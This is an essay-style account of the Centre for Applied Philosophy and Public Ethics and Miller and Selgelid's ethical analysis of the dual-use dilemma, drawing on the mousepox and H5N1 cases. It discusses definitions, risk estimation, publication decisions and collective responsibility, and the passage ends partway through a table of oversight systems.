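# The Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics on the dual-use dilemma in science and technology

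## The centre, its authors and what they mean by dual use

The dual-use dilemma is the choice facing scientists and the people who fund and govern them when research for a good end could also help someone else cause great harm. Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid, two philosophers at an Australian research centre, wrote one of the first extended ethical studies of it, and the example they use most is also Australian.

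In 2001 scientists reported in the *Journal of Virology* that they had made a virus far deadlier than they intended. Mice periodically breed out of control in parts of Australia, and the scientists hoped that an altered form of mousepox would make the mice infertile. The virus killed them instead, including naturally resistant and vaccinated mice. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, reports that it killed every vaccinated mouse and 60 per cent of the resistant ones. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, and people feared that someone might alter smallpox to overcome vaccination. Selgelid, who retells the case in his introduction to Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), regarded vaccination as the only defence against smallpox. Anyone attempting this would first need the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two secure facilities, as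 Miller and Selgelid (2007) point out in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*.

The experiment broke no rules. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the institutional biosafety committee of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and a government committee on genetic manipulation both reviewed the proposal beforehand. (An institutional biosafety committee reviews biological research proposals within a university or other research body.) The scientists had told them that a lethal virus was possible but unlikely. Neither committee raised concerns beyond routine containment. Before publishing, the scientists consulted colleagues and two leading authorities on smallpox, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The Australian government had no objection either,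 since it found no breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

Later that year somebody mailed anthrax to American senators and media figures, infecting 22 people and killing five. Policy on biology and terrorism followed quickly. In 2004 the US National Research Council published a report on the subject, which introduced the term "dual use dilemma", according to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015). Scientists and security experts wrote most of the early work on the dilemma.

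### The centre and its publications

Miller and Selgelid both worked at the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics, or CAPPE, in Canberra. The Australian Research Council granted more than $2.6 million to set it up, one of 11 centres funded from more than 90 applicants, according to Charles Sturt University's *CSU wins $3.7 million boost for research* (1999). Charles Sturt ran it in partnership with the University of Melbourne, and each university contributed an existing ethics centre. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics lists Miller as foundation director from 2000 to 2007, while Charles Sturt University's *$2.7 million for philosophy centre* (2003) gives the opening date as July 2001. The earlier year is more plausible, since the 2003 announcement credits the centre with more than 34 books by January of that year.

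After a review, the Research Council renewed the centre's funding for three years, and in August 2003 the Australian National University joined as a third partner, with Charles Sturt as host (Charles Sturt University, *Leading philosopher attracted back to Australia*, 2003). The last director appears to have been Suzanne Uniacke, whose term ran from July 2013 to December 2016 (Charles Sturt University, *Suzanne Uniacke*). The centre seems to have closed around then. Charles Sturt now supports a Practical and Public Ethics Research Group that works on similar topics.

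The centre's work on dual use began with a 2006 report commissioned by the National Security Science and Technology Unit of Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as a note in Miller and Selgelid (2008) explains. The report became the 2007 article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, and then a 76-page book under the same title. In their abstract, Miller and Selgelid call the book the first book-length treatment by professional ethicists and say that it offers an alternative to the National Research Council's position. In a review, Briggle (2009) found the book a clear and helpful introduction that policymakers and scientists should read.

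In January 2010 Selgelid and the sociologist Brian Rappert held a workshop in Canberra on promoting dual-use ethics, funded by the Wellcome Trust. It led to their 2013 volume, which includes a chapter by Miller. In 2011 Miller and Selgelid wrote a report for the Dutch Research Council with Koos van der Bruggen. Miller and Selgelid also kept in touch with the scientists. AAP's *Ferret Flu Experiments, Ethics and the Dual Use Problem* (2012) announced an evening at which both philosophers would lecture on bird flu research, with Ian Ramshaw, one of the mousepox team, on the panel.

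Miller then extended the analysis beyond biology to chemicals, nuclear science and cyber-technology in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018), a short book that also sets out a theory of collective responsibility. He is still a professor of philosophy at Charles Sturt University in Canberra, and the university's *Exploring Ethics in a Complex World* also lists a fellowship at Oxford. Selgelid had moved to Monash University in Melbourne by 2012, and an undated biography from ANU Press describes him as director of Monash's Centre for Human Bioethics.

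### Purposes, users and uses

The 2007 article starts from the idea that the same research can sometimes be used for harm as well as good. The words "dual" and "use" are both vague, and Miller and Selgelid analyse them in stages.

They begin with purposes, which may be good or harmful, and military or civilian. A civilian purpose can be harmful, as it would be if a drug company released a germ in order to sell the cure. A military purpose can be good, as it would be if an army in a just war studied an enemy's biological weapon to protect people from it. Military purposes therefore need to be divided further, into offensive and protective.

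That division is hard to apply, because people preparing a defence against a weapon have to learn much of what its maker knows. Miller and Selgelid give the example of Project Clear Vision, a secret American programme that between 1997 and 2000 built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading bacteria. Some government lawyers thought the tests were lawful as long as the intention was not offensive. Other officials replied that a weapon exists to inflict harm, whatever its builder intends.

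Primary users do the research or use it as the researchers intended, while secondary users turn it to some other, harmful purpose. Miller and Selgelid note that secondary users can be other researchers and their governments, not just terrorists or amateurs. They cite Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for the nuclear firm Urenco in the Netherlands before largely establishing Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

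The last distinction is between the use for which someone designed a thing and any other use. It is complicated by the fact that a researcher can have both an immediate aim and a further one. Suppose a scientist sets out to show how a vaccine can fail, with the further aim of making a better one. Miller and Selgelid call the immediate aim the design-purpose. A secondary user might exploit the weakness as the scientist described it, or might build on the finding to produce something the scientist never made, such as a deadlier smallpox where the original work concerned mousepox. In the second case, Miller and Selgelid suggest, the secondary user has a new design-purpose of their own.

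The mousepox research fits the scheme. Its purpose was good and civilian, its primary users were scientists working on pest control, and its secondary user is an imagined terrorist. Unusually, the terrorist would be exploiting a property that the scientists created by accident. The case still meets the definition, which requires only a good purpose at the start and a possible harmful purpose later.

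The scheme was still in use in 2025, when *Consent and its discontents*, a paper on the health database UK Biobank, took its definition of dual use from Miller and Selgelid and applied it to data rather than pathogens.

### How Miller narrowed the definition

Almost anything could count as dual use under the 2007 wording, and Miller's chapter in Rappert and Selgelid illustrates this with a baseball bat. Its inventor meant it for a game, but someone can also use it to hit a person over the head. Miller calls this dual use only in a trivial sense. The harm is small, whereas the term as scholars use it implies very great harm. The means is also old, because people have always hit one another with solid objects. Gunpowder, by contrast, offered a new way to harm people when it first appeared, and on a larger scale.

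The requirement that the means be new is harder to apply than the example suggests. Ron Jackson, one of the mousepox scientists, told the Federation of American Scientists that four earlier papers had described a comparable increase in deadliness in a related virus. If so, the mousepox experiment was new mainly because the virus overcame the vaccine, and a reviewer who asked only whether the general approach was new might not have flagged it.

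Miller also rules out accidents. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster was enormous, and negligence may have contributed to it, but no secondary user put the technology to an evil purpose. Guns and other things designed as weapons also fall outside the definition, because their primary use is to harm, even when the ultimate aim is good.

Miller's definition covers deliberate misuse but leaves out accidents. This keeps the concept tidy, but a regulator has to weigh both. When scientists in the Netherlands and the United States made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, critics warned that it might escape from the laboratory, among other dangers, and Selgelid himself lists escape alongside terrorism. Imperiale and Casadevall observe that the wider debate has largely moved from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse, to biosafety, which concerns accidents.

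Miller's 2018 book returns to the question with a grimmer tool than the bat. Farmers use machetes, and killers used them in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, yet a definition that took in machetes would take in nearly everything. Miller grants that any definition will be partly a matter of stipulation and compares three. Research or technology might count as dual use if it can serve:

- both military and civilian purposes;
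- both beneficial and harmful purposes, where the harm would come through weapons of mass destruction;
- both beneficial and harmful purposes, where the harm would either come through weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction, or be on a large scale without any weapon.

The first sense is the older one. One contribution to *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that before 2001 people mostly used the term for technologies with both civilian and military uses, commonly in export control agreements. The mousepox study introduced the contrast between benign and malign uses. The same contribution gives a good reason to keep the two senses apart. A poxvirus that killed everyone it infected would have obvious malign uses but doubtful military ones, since no army could control it once it was spreading.

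Miller prefers the third definition, at least as a preliminary one, because of gain-of-function research. This research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily among people. Someone could use the results to cause a catastrophe without building a weapon or serving an army, and the first two definitions would not cover that case.

The third, however, does not obviously exclude the machete, because the killers in Rwanda used it as a weapon on a vast scale. The 2013 condition that the means of harm be new does exclude it, so the two texts are best read together.

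### Why many dilemmas are not strict ones

In the strict sense, a dilemma offers two equally bad options. Miller says in the 2013 chapter that many dual-use cases, perhaps most, are not dilemmas in this sense. There may be three options or many more, and one may be better than the rest, sometimes fairly obviously so to any reasonable and morally sensitive person. He keeps the word because every option still has a significant moral drawback. In the mousepox case, scientists could forgo a treatment for mouse plagues, or they could pursue it and foreseeably give others a means to do evil, which violates what he calls the no means to harm principle.

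Some apparent dilemmas turn out to be disagreements about fact. Supporters of the bird flu research said it would help to produce vaccines, but critics said it probably would not. Miller points out that if the critics are right, the justification for doing the work fails, so there is no dilemma.

His account of mousepox has its own weakness, because it relies on hindsight. He presents the choice as one between doing the research and not doing it, but the reviewers knew only of a remote chance that the virus would kill mice, and no one expected it to overcome a vaccine. The scientists knowingly faced a hard choice only later, when they had the result and had to decide whether to publish.

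### Does the danger lie in the research?

Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, make a more basic criticism of the phrase "one and the same piece of scientific research". They quote the opening of the 2007 article as typical of how people talk about dual use, and argue that it puts the danger in the wrong place by implying that an outsider could pick up a study and readily misapply it.

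They give three reasons for doubt. First, much of what makes an experiment work is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and teamwork and which no journal article can convey. Second, research does not lead directly to weapons. Development, production and testing each need different experts and an organisation to coordinate them, and historical studies of the American, Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes describe how often these demands held the programmes back. Third, whether knowledge is dangerous depends on the setting. The same technique can belong to a defence programme or a weapons programme, and one cannot tell which from the technique alone.

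Marris and her colleagues base this on years of taking part in scientific and policy meetings and on a review of the literature. The term "tacit knowledge" did not appear in any of six influential reports they name. They conclude that worries about synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and systems) are exaggerated and, worse, misplaced, so that the resulting policies do little good.

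This reading of Miller and Selgelid is partly unfair. Their 2007 article says more than once that would-be attackers face obstacles, including the risk to themselves and a lack of know-how. It treats the dilemma as one for governments as well as researchers. Its secondary users include states with large scientific staffs, for whom a shortage of tacit knowledge is much less of a barrier. By 2013 Miller was also writing of a "discrete piece, or ongoing program" of research, which ties the dilemma less closely to the single study. But the 2007 article also asserts that terrorists with minimal training could do damage with germs found in nature, which is the kind of quick step from knowledge to attack that Marris and colleagues complain about.

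Evans offers a way to keep the definition while accepting much of the criticism, by attributing the potential for good or harm to research together with the people and institutions around it. Bird flu studies can lead to vaccinations only if firms make enough vaccine and health services deliver it, so an assessment that ignores those steps will misjudge the benefit. The potential can also belong to a whole community. Evans argues that as synthetic biology makes biological work easier for people with less training, the risk spreads through the field and is no longer confined to particular experiments. Marris and colleagues doubt that the work is becoming so easy, which is an empirical question.

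It matters in practice because Miller and Selgelid, in a passage that Evans quotes, propose to measure danger by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. An editor or a committee with only a manuscript can form some idea of how bad the outcome might be. But the probability depends on who else has the skill, staff and equipment to misuse the work, and the manuscript contains very little of that information.

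## Deciding whether to carry out and publish a dangerous study

Miller and Selgelid start from a presumption in favour of research, since knowledge and free inquiry are both good, and ask what could defeat it. The presumption fails immediately for research meant to produce biological weapons for use or stockpiling. The alleged Soviet attempt to combine smallpox with Ebola, for example, does not count as dual-use because it had no good purpose to weigh against the harm. For other research, they begin with a list and do not expect one reader to judge from a manuscript how dangerous it is.

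### Which experiments need a closer look

The list contains eleven types of "experiments of concern", meaning biological experiments that deserve review because the results could help someone make a weapon. Seven come from the US National Research Council's 2004 report. Three would make a germ deadlier, more contagious or able to infect new species. Three would make vaccines, drugs or detection tests less effective against it. The last would turn a germ or toxin into a weapon. Miller and Selgelid add four that have more to do with obtaining a dangerous germ than with altering one. These are reading its genetic code, synthesising it, recovering a germ from the past, and doing any experiment with smallpox.

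An experiment on the list may still be acceptable. Scientists who develop an antibiotic routinely check whether bacteria can become resistant to it, and doctors need to know the answer. Miller and Selgelid expect reviewers to forbid some of the listed experiments and allow others under strict safety and security conditions. Because the list covers so much ordinary work, reviewers still have most of the decision to make once they know an experiment is on it.

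The list also sorts experiments by their results, which are unknown when a study is proposed. The mousepox researchers aimed to cause infertility, which is not on the list, so a reviewer would have flagged their proposal only by taking seriously the small chance of creating a lethal virus.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity tried to solve this by limiting its concern to research that one could "reasonably" expect to be open to direct misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall, who served on the board for nine years, conclude in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) that this test is too subjective and requires a risk assessment that most scientists, reviewers and editors cannot make. They also criticise lists of named germs, which they compare to searching under a lamppost. Hardly any experts anticipated the spread of Zika virus, for instance.

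American policy still relies on this kind of forecast. In May 2025 an executive order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) write in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* that the order defines such research by the outcomes its scientists seek and by whether it could have significant consequences for society. Read literally, a test of what scientists seek would miss the mousepox study, because its scientists were not trying to make a deadlier virus.

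### Three questions and a rough measure of danger

Once an experiment is on the list, Miller and Selgelid ask three questions and assign each to different experts:

- Could the work produce something dangerous, such as a deadlier germ or the knowledge of how to make one? Biologists are best placed to say.
- Would someone then turn it into a weapon and use it? This is for security experts, with help from engineers and others.
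- How bad would the consequences for health be? Public health experts should answer, because the toll depends on hospitals and other resources as well as on the germ.

The answers help to give a rough measure of danger, which is the probability of misuse times the harm it would cause. The probability depends on the answers to both of the first two questions, because misuse requires a dangerous result and somebody able and willing to exploit it.

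Suppose, to use invented numbers, that misuse of a study would kill one million people and that the study would save 20 lives on average. Expected deaths equal expected lives saved when the probability of misuse is 20 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. The experts would arrive at that figure if, say, biologists estimated a 1 in 100 chance of a dangerous result and security experts estimated a 1 in 500 chance that someone would then misuse it. If the true probability is lower, the study would save more lives on average than its misuse would take.

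But suppose the experts can say only that the probability lies between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000. The expected deaths then range from 1 to 100. The 20 lives saved fall inside that range, so we can't tell from the calculation whether the expected deaths would outnumber the lives saved.

Michael Smithson, a psychologist at the Australian National University, describes the same difficulty in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid. In one illustration, he scores three policies roughly as follows, where 1 is the best outcome and 0 the worst.

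| Policy | Score if nobody misuses the research | Score if somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 1 | 0 |
| Regulate it | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Prohibit it | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Compared with leaving research alone, regulation loses 0.01 if nobody misuses the work and gains 0.1 if somebody does. The gain is ten times the loss, so regulation is the better policy unless the odds against misuse are longer than 10 to 1. The same reasoning favours prohibition only when the odds against misuse are shorter than about 2 to 1. Smithson imagines experts who put the odds somewhere between 5 to 1 and 50 to 1. (He calls these the odds of misuse, but his formula needs the odds against it.) Regulation is the better policy at 5 to 1 and leaving the research alone is better at 50 to 1, so the experts' estimate is too wide to decide between them.

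The range experts give may be too narrow. Smithson reports that when people give a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer, the range typically contains it less than half the time, and that experts are overconfident too.

Real estimates can differ far more than these invented ones. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016) cites estimates of the risk from an altered flu virus escaping from a laboratory. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two critics of the research, calculated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch bird flu study, started from some of the same data, allowed for his own precautions, and concluded that an accident would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. The risk of terrorists exploiting published research should be even harder to estimate, because nobody has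 a record of it comparable to laboratories' records of past accidents.

Miller and Selgelid themselves warn against overconfidence in these probabilities. They point out that attackers and defenders respond to one another, so an estimate can go out of date as soon as somebody acts on it. They also worry that counting lives leaves out people's rights. The calculation is still useful for showing which disagreements matter. In the invented case, experts who agreed that the probability was below 1 in 50,000 could stop arguing about how far below.

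### The no means to harm principle

A calculation of this kind treats all deaths alike, whoever causes them. Miller's chapter in the 2013 volume adds the "no means to harm" principle, which does not treat them alike. Under this principle, one should not foreseeably give others the means to intentionally do great harm, even if one does not intend to help them. The principle assumes that the means could do great harm and that the other people would use them to do it if they had the chance.

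Suzanne Uniacke, the centre's last director, defends a related idea in the same volume. Everyone has some obligation to prevent harm by others, but the obligation is stricter for a person who supplied the means. A scientist therefore has a reason for restraint that a bystander lacks, even if a study would probably save more lives than it would end.

Other considerations can override the principle. Miller's example is that one may give guns to the police so that they can defend themselves and others. This example is not very helpful, because police officers who use guns only in defence would not do great harm given the chance, so the principle may not apply to them. A closer parallel would be a scientist who reveals a weakness in a vaccine so that its makers can fix it, knowing that an attacker may read the paper too. A large and likely benefit could justify revealing the weakness. Miller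 says that how large the benefit must be is a matter of judgement, mainly because future harms are uncertain.

The principle also depends on the word "foreseeably", and people disagree about whether the mousepox result was foreseeable. Miller and Selgelid wrote in 2007 that, arguably, nobody could realistically have predicted that work on a contraceptive for mice might lead to vaccine-resistant smallpox. Other scientists said the result was predictable. Each side may be right about a different result, because the earlier papers that Ron Jackson mentioned made a deadlier virus foreseeable, but not one that could overcome a vaccine.

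If "foreseeable" covered only what researchers actually foresaw, they could satisfy the principle by not looking for risks. A better test is what a well-informed reviewer could have foreseen with reasonable effort. By that standard, somebody should probably have examined the mousepox proposal more closely.

### Looking for another option

Miller and Selgelid usually prefer to resolve a dilemma by looking for a third option that avoids the trade-off, rather than by weighing the original two more carefully. They call this approach "designing-in ethics". Better laboratory locks, for example, cost money but do not reduce scientific freedom. Licensing the machines that make DNA would reduce an attacker's opportunities even if nobody knew how likely an attack was. For publication, they suggest releasing a finding without the details readers would need to repeat the experiment, while giving people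 with security clearance enough detail to check the finding.

Smithson's arithmetic gives some support to looking for an option between allowing research and banning it. Suppose a committee has only those two choices and insists on odds of at least 10 to 1 against misuse before allowing research. Suppose also that a ban would raise the score after misuse only from 0 to 0.1. The committee must then accept that a ban lowers the score by no more than 0.01 when nobody would have misused the work. Few people think a ban does so little harm. A committee that can also regulate research can be cautious and still accept that a ban would seriously damage science.

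Another option is to run a safer experiment. Selgelid lists proposals such as using weakened strains, or strains for which a vaccine exists. The US health department's rules for funding research on potential pandemic germs include a principle on replacing risky experiments with alternatives. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objects that this principle overlooks how different experiments can promote the same values. If a study aims to protect people from flu, an experiment that answers a different question might protect them just as well.

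Even the third option sometimes involves a trade-off. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* received a paper about a new botulinum toxin that existing antidotes apparently could not neutralise. The journal published the finding but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until an antidote was available, which is close to what Miller and Selgelid recommend. Imperiale and Casadevall recount that this prevented other scientists from verifying the claim or starting work on a remedy. Later research showed that existing antidotes did work, so the secrecy was unnecessary and had also delayed this discovery. Imperiale and Casadevall still consider the decision responsible, given the apparent danger.

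### Freedom of inquiry and publication

The main objection to withholding results is that it violates freedom of inquiry, which Miller and Selgelid regard as a human right. They argue that to inquire is to seek the truth by reasoning with others, because people need others to test and discuss their ideas, so the right to inquire requires a right to communicate. Universities exist partly so that people can exercise this right. An Australian academic who studies politics in China or Indonesia may therefore publish even if the work harms Australia's diplomatic or economic interests.

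The right is not absolute, however, because it can conflict with the right to life. Miller and Selgelid think the risk of terrorism can justify censoring some biological research, but only if whoever wants to suppress a study shows a high risk that terrorists would misuse that particular result.

A more practical objection is that science needs openness to progress. Miller and Selgelid reply that nuclear physics has advanced despite a long history of censorship, and that industry keeps trade secrets. They concede that science might have advanced further with more openness, and that nuclear physics depended on work that Einstein and others had published freely, but they argue that progress is one good among several. They imagine a researcher who discovers an easy way to make a microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. They say the researcher should not publish until a vaccine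 or treatment is widely available, but can meanwhile confidentially inform those who need to know.

Ian Ramshaw of the mousepox team thinks it is too late for censorship, because the literature already contains enough dangerous information for anyone determined to use it. This is a fair point about many papers, but not about a discovery more dangerous than anything already published. Miller and Selgelid add that information buried in old journals is less useful to an attacker than a paper that explains its significance for weapons. In February 2003 a group of journal editors and authors accepted that an editor might occasionally have to modify or reject a paper because publishing it would do more harm than good.

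Miller and Selgelid separate the hard cases from the rest by dividing dual-use research into two tiers. Someone could misuse the results of first-tier research directly, while misusing second-tier results would take much more work. They put the mousepox research in the first tier, along with the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Their second-tier example began as research on preventing the body from rejecting transplants. Only first-tier findings might need to be censored, or published without the details needed to repeat the work.

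The tiers are a sensible way to limit censorship, but they are harder to apply than the examples suggest. Miller and Selgelid acknowledge that directness is a matter of degree. Even the mousepox study fits awkwardly in the first tier, since an attacker would have to obtain smallpox and then make the technique work in that virus. If Marris and her colleagues are right about tacit knowledge, reviewers will tend to put too much in the first tier. Leaving out the methods does not always help, because sometimes the idea is the dangerous part and any trained biologist could work out the rest.

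### The bird flu papers

The two teams that ran the ferret experiments on H5N1 bird flu wanted to learn whether the virus could evolve in nature to cause a human pandemic. In December 2011, the US advisory board recommended that they publish their main findings but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. Miller and Selgelid had suggested almost exactly this for first-tier research. But the board later approved revised versions, and by June 2012 both papers had appeared in full.

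One reason was legal. Imperiale and Casadevall explain that a 1985 presidential directive gave American officials only two choices for basic research, to classify it or to allow open publication. Classification was impractical because the teams had done the work in the open, and export controls were the only legal middle course. Miller and Selgelid's third option required a system for giving the details to selected people, which the United States did not have.

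Withholding the details would have reduced the risk, but it would also have removed much of the claimed benefit. Supporters said the results would help health workers recognise dangerous strains in nature, but for that, laboratories around the world would need to know which changes to look for. Evans notes that the World Health Organization's plans for pandemic flu rely on countries sharing information.

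Critics disputed that benefit. They said that a natural pandemic strain might have different mutations, and that surveillance was too weak to catch one in time. Lipsitch and Alison Galvani also questioned whether results in ferrets would hold in people. Imperiale and Casadevall replied that if this was a reason to doubt the benefits, it was equally a reason to doubt the risks. They were right that both sides had to use the same standard, but their reply does not show that the benefits were large enough. The approval rested on a judgement that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the earlier calculations could not settle whether they did.

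### Benefits and harms that depend on other people

Evans uses two ideas to support the point that research does good or harm only through the people and institutions around it. The value of a study is relational when it depends on other people doing their part, as the value of flu research depends on vaccine makers and health services. Value is positional when it depends on someone else lacking something. Security is positional, for example, because it depends partly on would-be attackers lacking the means to attack.

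The expected benefit depends on whether others deliver the vaccine. In the invented example, the study saved 20 lives on average. If that figure assumed the vaccine would always be delivered, but companies and health services would deliver it only half the time, the study saves 10, and the break-even probability of misuse falls from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. Harm also depends on what others do. A state weapons programme is a joint effort by many laboratories and factories, whereas a terrorist is more likely to exploit other people's published work, and the two call for different defences.

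Evans's account also gives governments options besides censoring a paper, such as changing how they fund science or improving disease surveillance and forensics. But he warns that schools and hospitals that take on security work may neglect their proper purposes. His account requires estimating more probabilities, and does not make this any easier. Its advantage is that some of the missing information, such as how much vaccine the world can produce, is much easier to find than a terrorist's intentions.

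### A scale instead of a line

The National Institutes of Health commissioned Selgelid's 2016 ethical analysis at a later stage of the bird flu dispute, after the US government paused funding in 2014 for certain gain-of-function experiments on flu and two other viruses.

Selgelid uses an invented example to show that even exact probabilities and death tolls might not settle whether to carry out a study. Without a certain bird flu study, there is a 10 per cent chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million. With the study, better control measures might reduce the deaths from a natural pandemic, but an accident or an attack might cause a worse one, and the expected toll is 9.66 million. The study should go ahead if the rule is to minimise expected deaths, but not if the rule is to avoid the worst case, which is 2.5 billion deaths with the study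 and 100 million without it. Selgelid thinks each rule is reasonable in some circumstances but neither is right in all of them.

He therefore offers eight considerations, all of them matters of degree:

- how important the research question is;
- whether the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks;
- how far the researchers have reduced the risks;
- how manageable the remaining risks are;
- how fairly the risks and benefits fall on different people;
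- how well the decision reflects the public's values;
- how good the evidence is;
- how far other countries accept the research.

A study can do better or worse on each of the eight counts, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This avoids implying that risk becomes unacceptable at an exact point. But two committees could agree about a study on all eight and still reach opposite decisions, because Selgelid does not say how much weight each should have. He accepts that there may be no clear right answer for studies in the middle of the scale.

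He is more definite about timing. Refusing to fund a study needs less justification than censoring one, because it does not directly interfere with anyone's freedom of speech. By 2013 the US health department had decided to fund gain-of-function research only if it expected the researchers to publish. Under that rule, officials who think a result would be too dangerous to publish should refuse funding at the start, before there is a result to suppress. But they would have to predict the result, and nobody predicted the mousepox result.

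## Who is responsible and who should decide

No single profession can answer all of Miller and Selgelid's questions about a dangerous study, so it is not obvious who has a duty to prevent misuse or who should make the final decision. Miller discusses the duty in his chapter of the book edited by Rappert and Selgelid, and the 2007 article compares five ways of making the decisions.

### Science as joint action

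Miller takes his picture of science from Michael Polanyi, a scientist and philosopher who wrote in 1951 that the world's scientists are like a team. Each chooses their own problems and adjusts to what the others discover, and Polanyi thought orders from above would ruin this cooperation. Miller finds this picture acceptable but limited, and he uses it to argue that scientists share duties as well as freedom.

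Miller defines a joint action as several people's individual actions directed at an end that they share and that none of them achieves alone. Each person acts on condition that the others do their part, and they all correctly believe that they share the end. Joint actions range in scale from two laboratory assistants lifting equipment onto a bench to the building of the Great Wall of China.

Miller calls a joint action epistemic when its shared end is knowledge. Miller counts gaining knowledge as action because scientists decide what to investigate, draw inferences and judge between rival answers, even though someone who watches litmus paper turn blue can't help believing that it is blue. Scientists also rely on one another, since nobody can claim to know a cure for cancer until other people have repeated the experiments.

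Scientists work together to produce the knowledge that a terrorist would gain from a dangerous study. Miller concludes that they also ought to work together to prevent its misuse, through education and regulation. This makes the "no means to harm" principle a duty of professions and institutions as well as individuals.

### Full, partial and no responsibility

On Miller's account, people have collective moral responsibility when they jointly do something, or jointly have the institutional task of doing it, and the action or its foreseeable outcome matters morally. Each person's share of the responsibility varies. If five men each stab a sixth man once and he dies, each is fully responsible, even though no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. Someone who makes a tiny contribution to a very large project over many years, such as a scientist on the Human Genome Project, may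 have only a minimal share. People may have no responsibility for a harm that is improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's actions.

A scientist's responsibility may also shrink when someone else chooses to do the harm, though it does not necessarily disappear. Miller thinks that in many dual-use cases scientists are responsible only for failing to take adequate precautions. But he holds the thousands who worked on state biological weapons programmes directly responsible for the weapons' existence.

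The exemption for remote harms is too generous as it stands. It depends on how likely a harm is but not on how bad it would be, and people worry about dual-use research because an unlikely event could kill a great many people. The mousepox scientists could have claimed the exemption because anyone who wanted to apply their result to smallpox faced obstacles. The duty to take precautions fits their case better, and they arguably met it by seeking advice before publishing.

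Responsibilities can also conflict. A scientist in a biodefence laboratory may have a duty to their employer to study germs that resist vaccines, and a duty as a human being not to give others the means to do great harm. Miller questions whether the first is a moral duty, but he does not say what the scientist should do.

### May scientists leave the consequences to others?

Some scientists have denied that they need to think about misuse. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American project to build the atomic bomb, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you do it first and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this view scientific isolationism, which holds that people may make decisions about science without morally assessing how others are likely to use the results.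 This differs from the view that the state should leave scientists alone, because a scientist who is legally free to publish still has to decide whether to do so.

Douglas says most people think that a firm selling weapons, or chemicals that customers could turn into illegal drugs, should consider what the customers will do with them. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so Douglas argues that the isolationist must explain why it should be treated differently.

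Even if knowledge is valuable in itself, this would excuse scientists from considering misuse only if the value of knowledge outweighed nearly everything else. If it did, society should fund hospitals and schools only so far as they helped science.

Another objection is that nobody can predict how people will use a discovery. Douglas answers that governments face similar uncertainty when they decide whether firms may sell arms to rebels in a civil war, and few people would let governments ignore the likely uses of those arms. Individual scientists have little time for such assessments, but a specialist agency could do much of the work for them.

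Douglas then considers a weaker view, which excuses only individual researchers and research groups, who might say that if they abandon a project, somebody else will soon complete it. The bird flu researchers are a counterexample. In January 2012 they agreed to stop their most controversial work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas adds that a person may have reason not to join a group that does wrong together, even if their own contribution makes no difference, as people often say about carbon emissions. This point usefully supplements Miller's account, which gives each member of a very large project so small a share of responsibility that they might feel free to ignore it.

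The most promising defence of isolationism is a division of moral labour. A lawyer argues for the client and relies on the legal system to produce fair verdicts. Scientists might likewise pursue knowledge and leave the question of misuse to regulators, who have the right expertise and can assess whole types of research at once. Douglas objects that this works only if regulators do their part, and in 2014 most research funders and ethics committees did not consider misuse. Douglas adds that even with good regulators, scientists could make a quick check with little effort in the rare cases where the danger is clear and severe. Since those are the cases that raise a dual-use dilemma, the division of labour does not excuse scientists from considering misuse in them. Douglas tentatively rejects both versions.

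### Four collective-action problems

Even scientists who accept the duty may find it hard to act on. Miller identifies four collective-action problems that affect dual-use research. In a collective-action problem, each party pursues its own interest and everyone ends up worse off than if they had cooperated.

A firm may suspect that an experiment is too dangerous but run it anyway because it expects a less scrupulous competitor to run it. Its scientists may disagree, but as employees they might not make the decision. Universities face similar pressure, though they and their researchers compete mainly for status and the funding that helps them gain it. States also want their own laboratories to stay ahead, for economic and military reasons, and no enforceable international law restrains them. Miller concludes that one cannot necessarily rely on governments to regulate their own scientists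 in the interests of humanity.

The fourth problem is free-riding. Scientists developing weapons in secret can read everything that open scientists publish, share nothing in return and perhaps overtake them, even if Polanyi is right that open science is the fastest way to gain knowledge.

A rule that binds all competitors equally would help with rivalry between firms, universities or states, because nobody would lose by obeying it. Free-riding needs a different remedy. It is a reason to publish less, but if Polanyi is right, publishing less would also slow the open scientists down.

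### Five ways to divide six decisions

Miller and Selgelid compare five systems of oversight, from the least restrictive to the most. Each system gives an answer on six matters.

| Decision | Individual scientists | Institution | Institution with government regulation | Independent authority | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether research is permissible | Researcher decides | Institution decides | Institution decides | Authority decides | Government decides |
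| Physical security | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Licensing of dual-use technology | None | None | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
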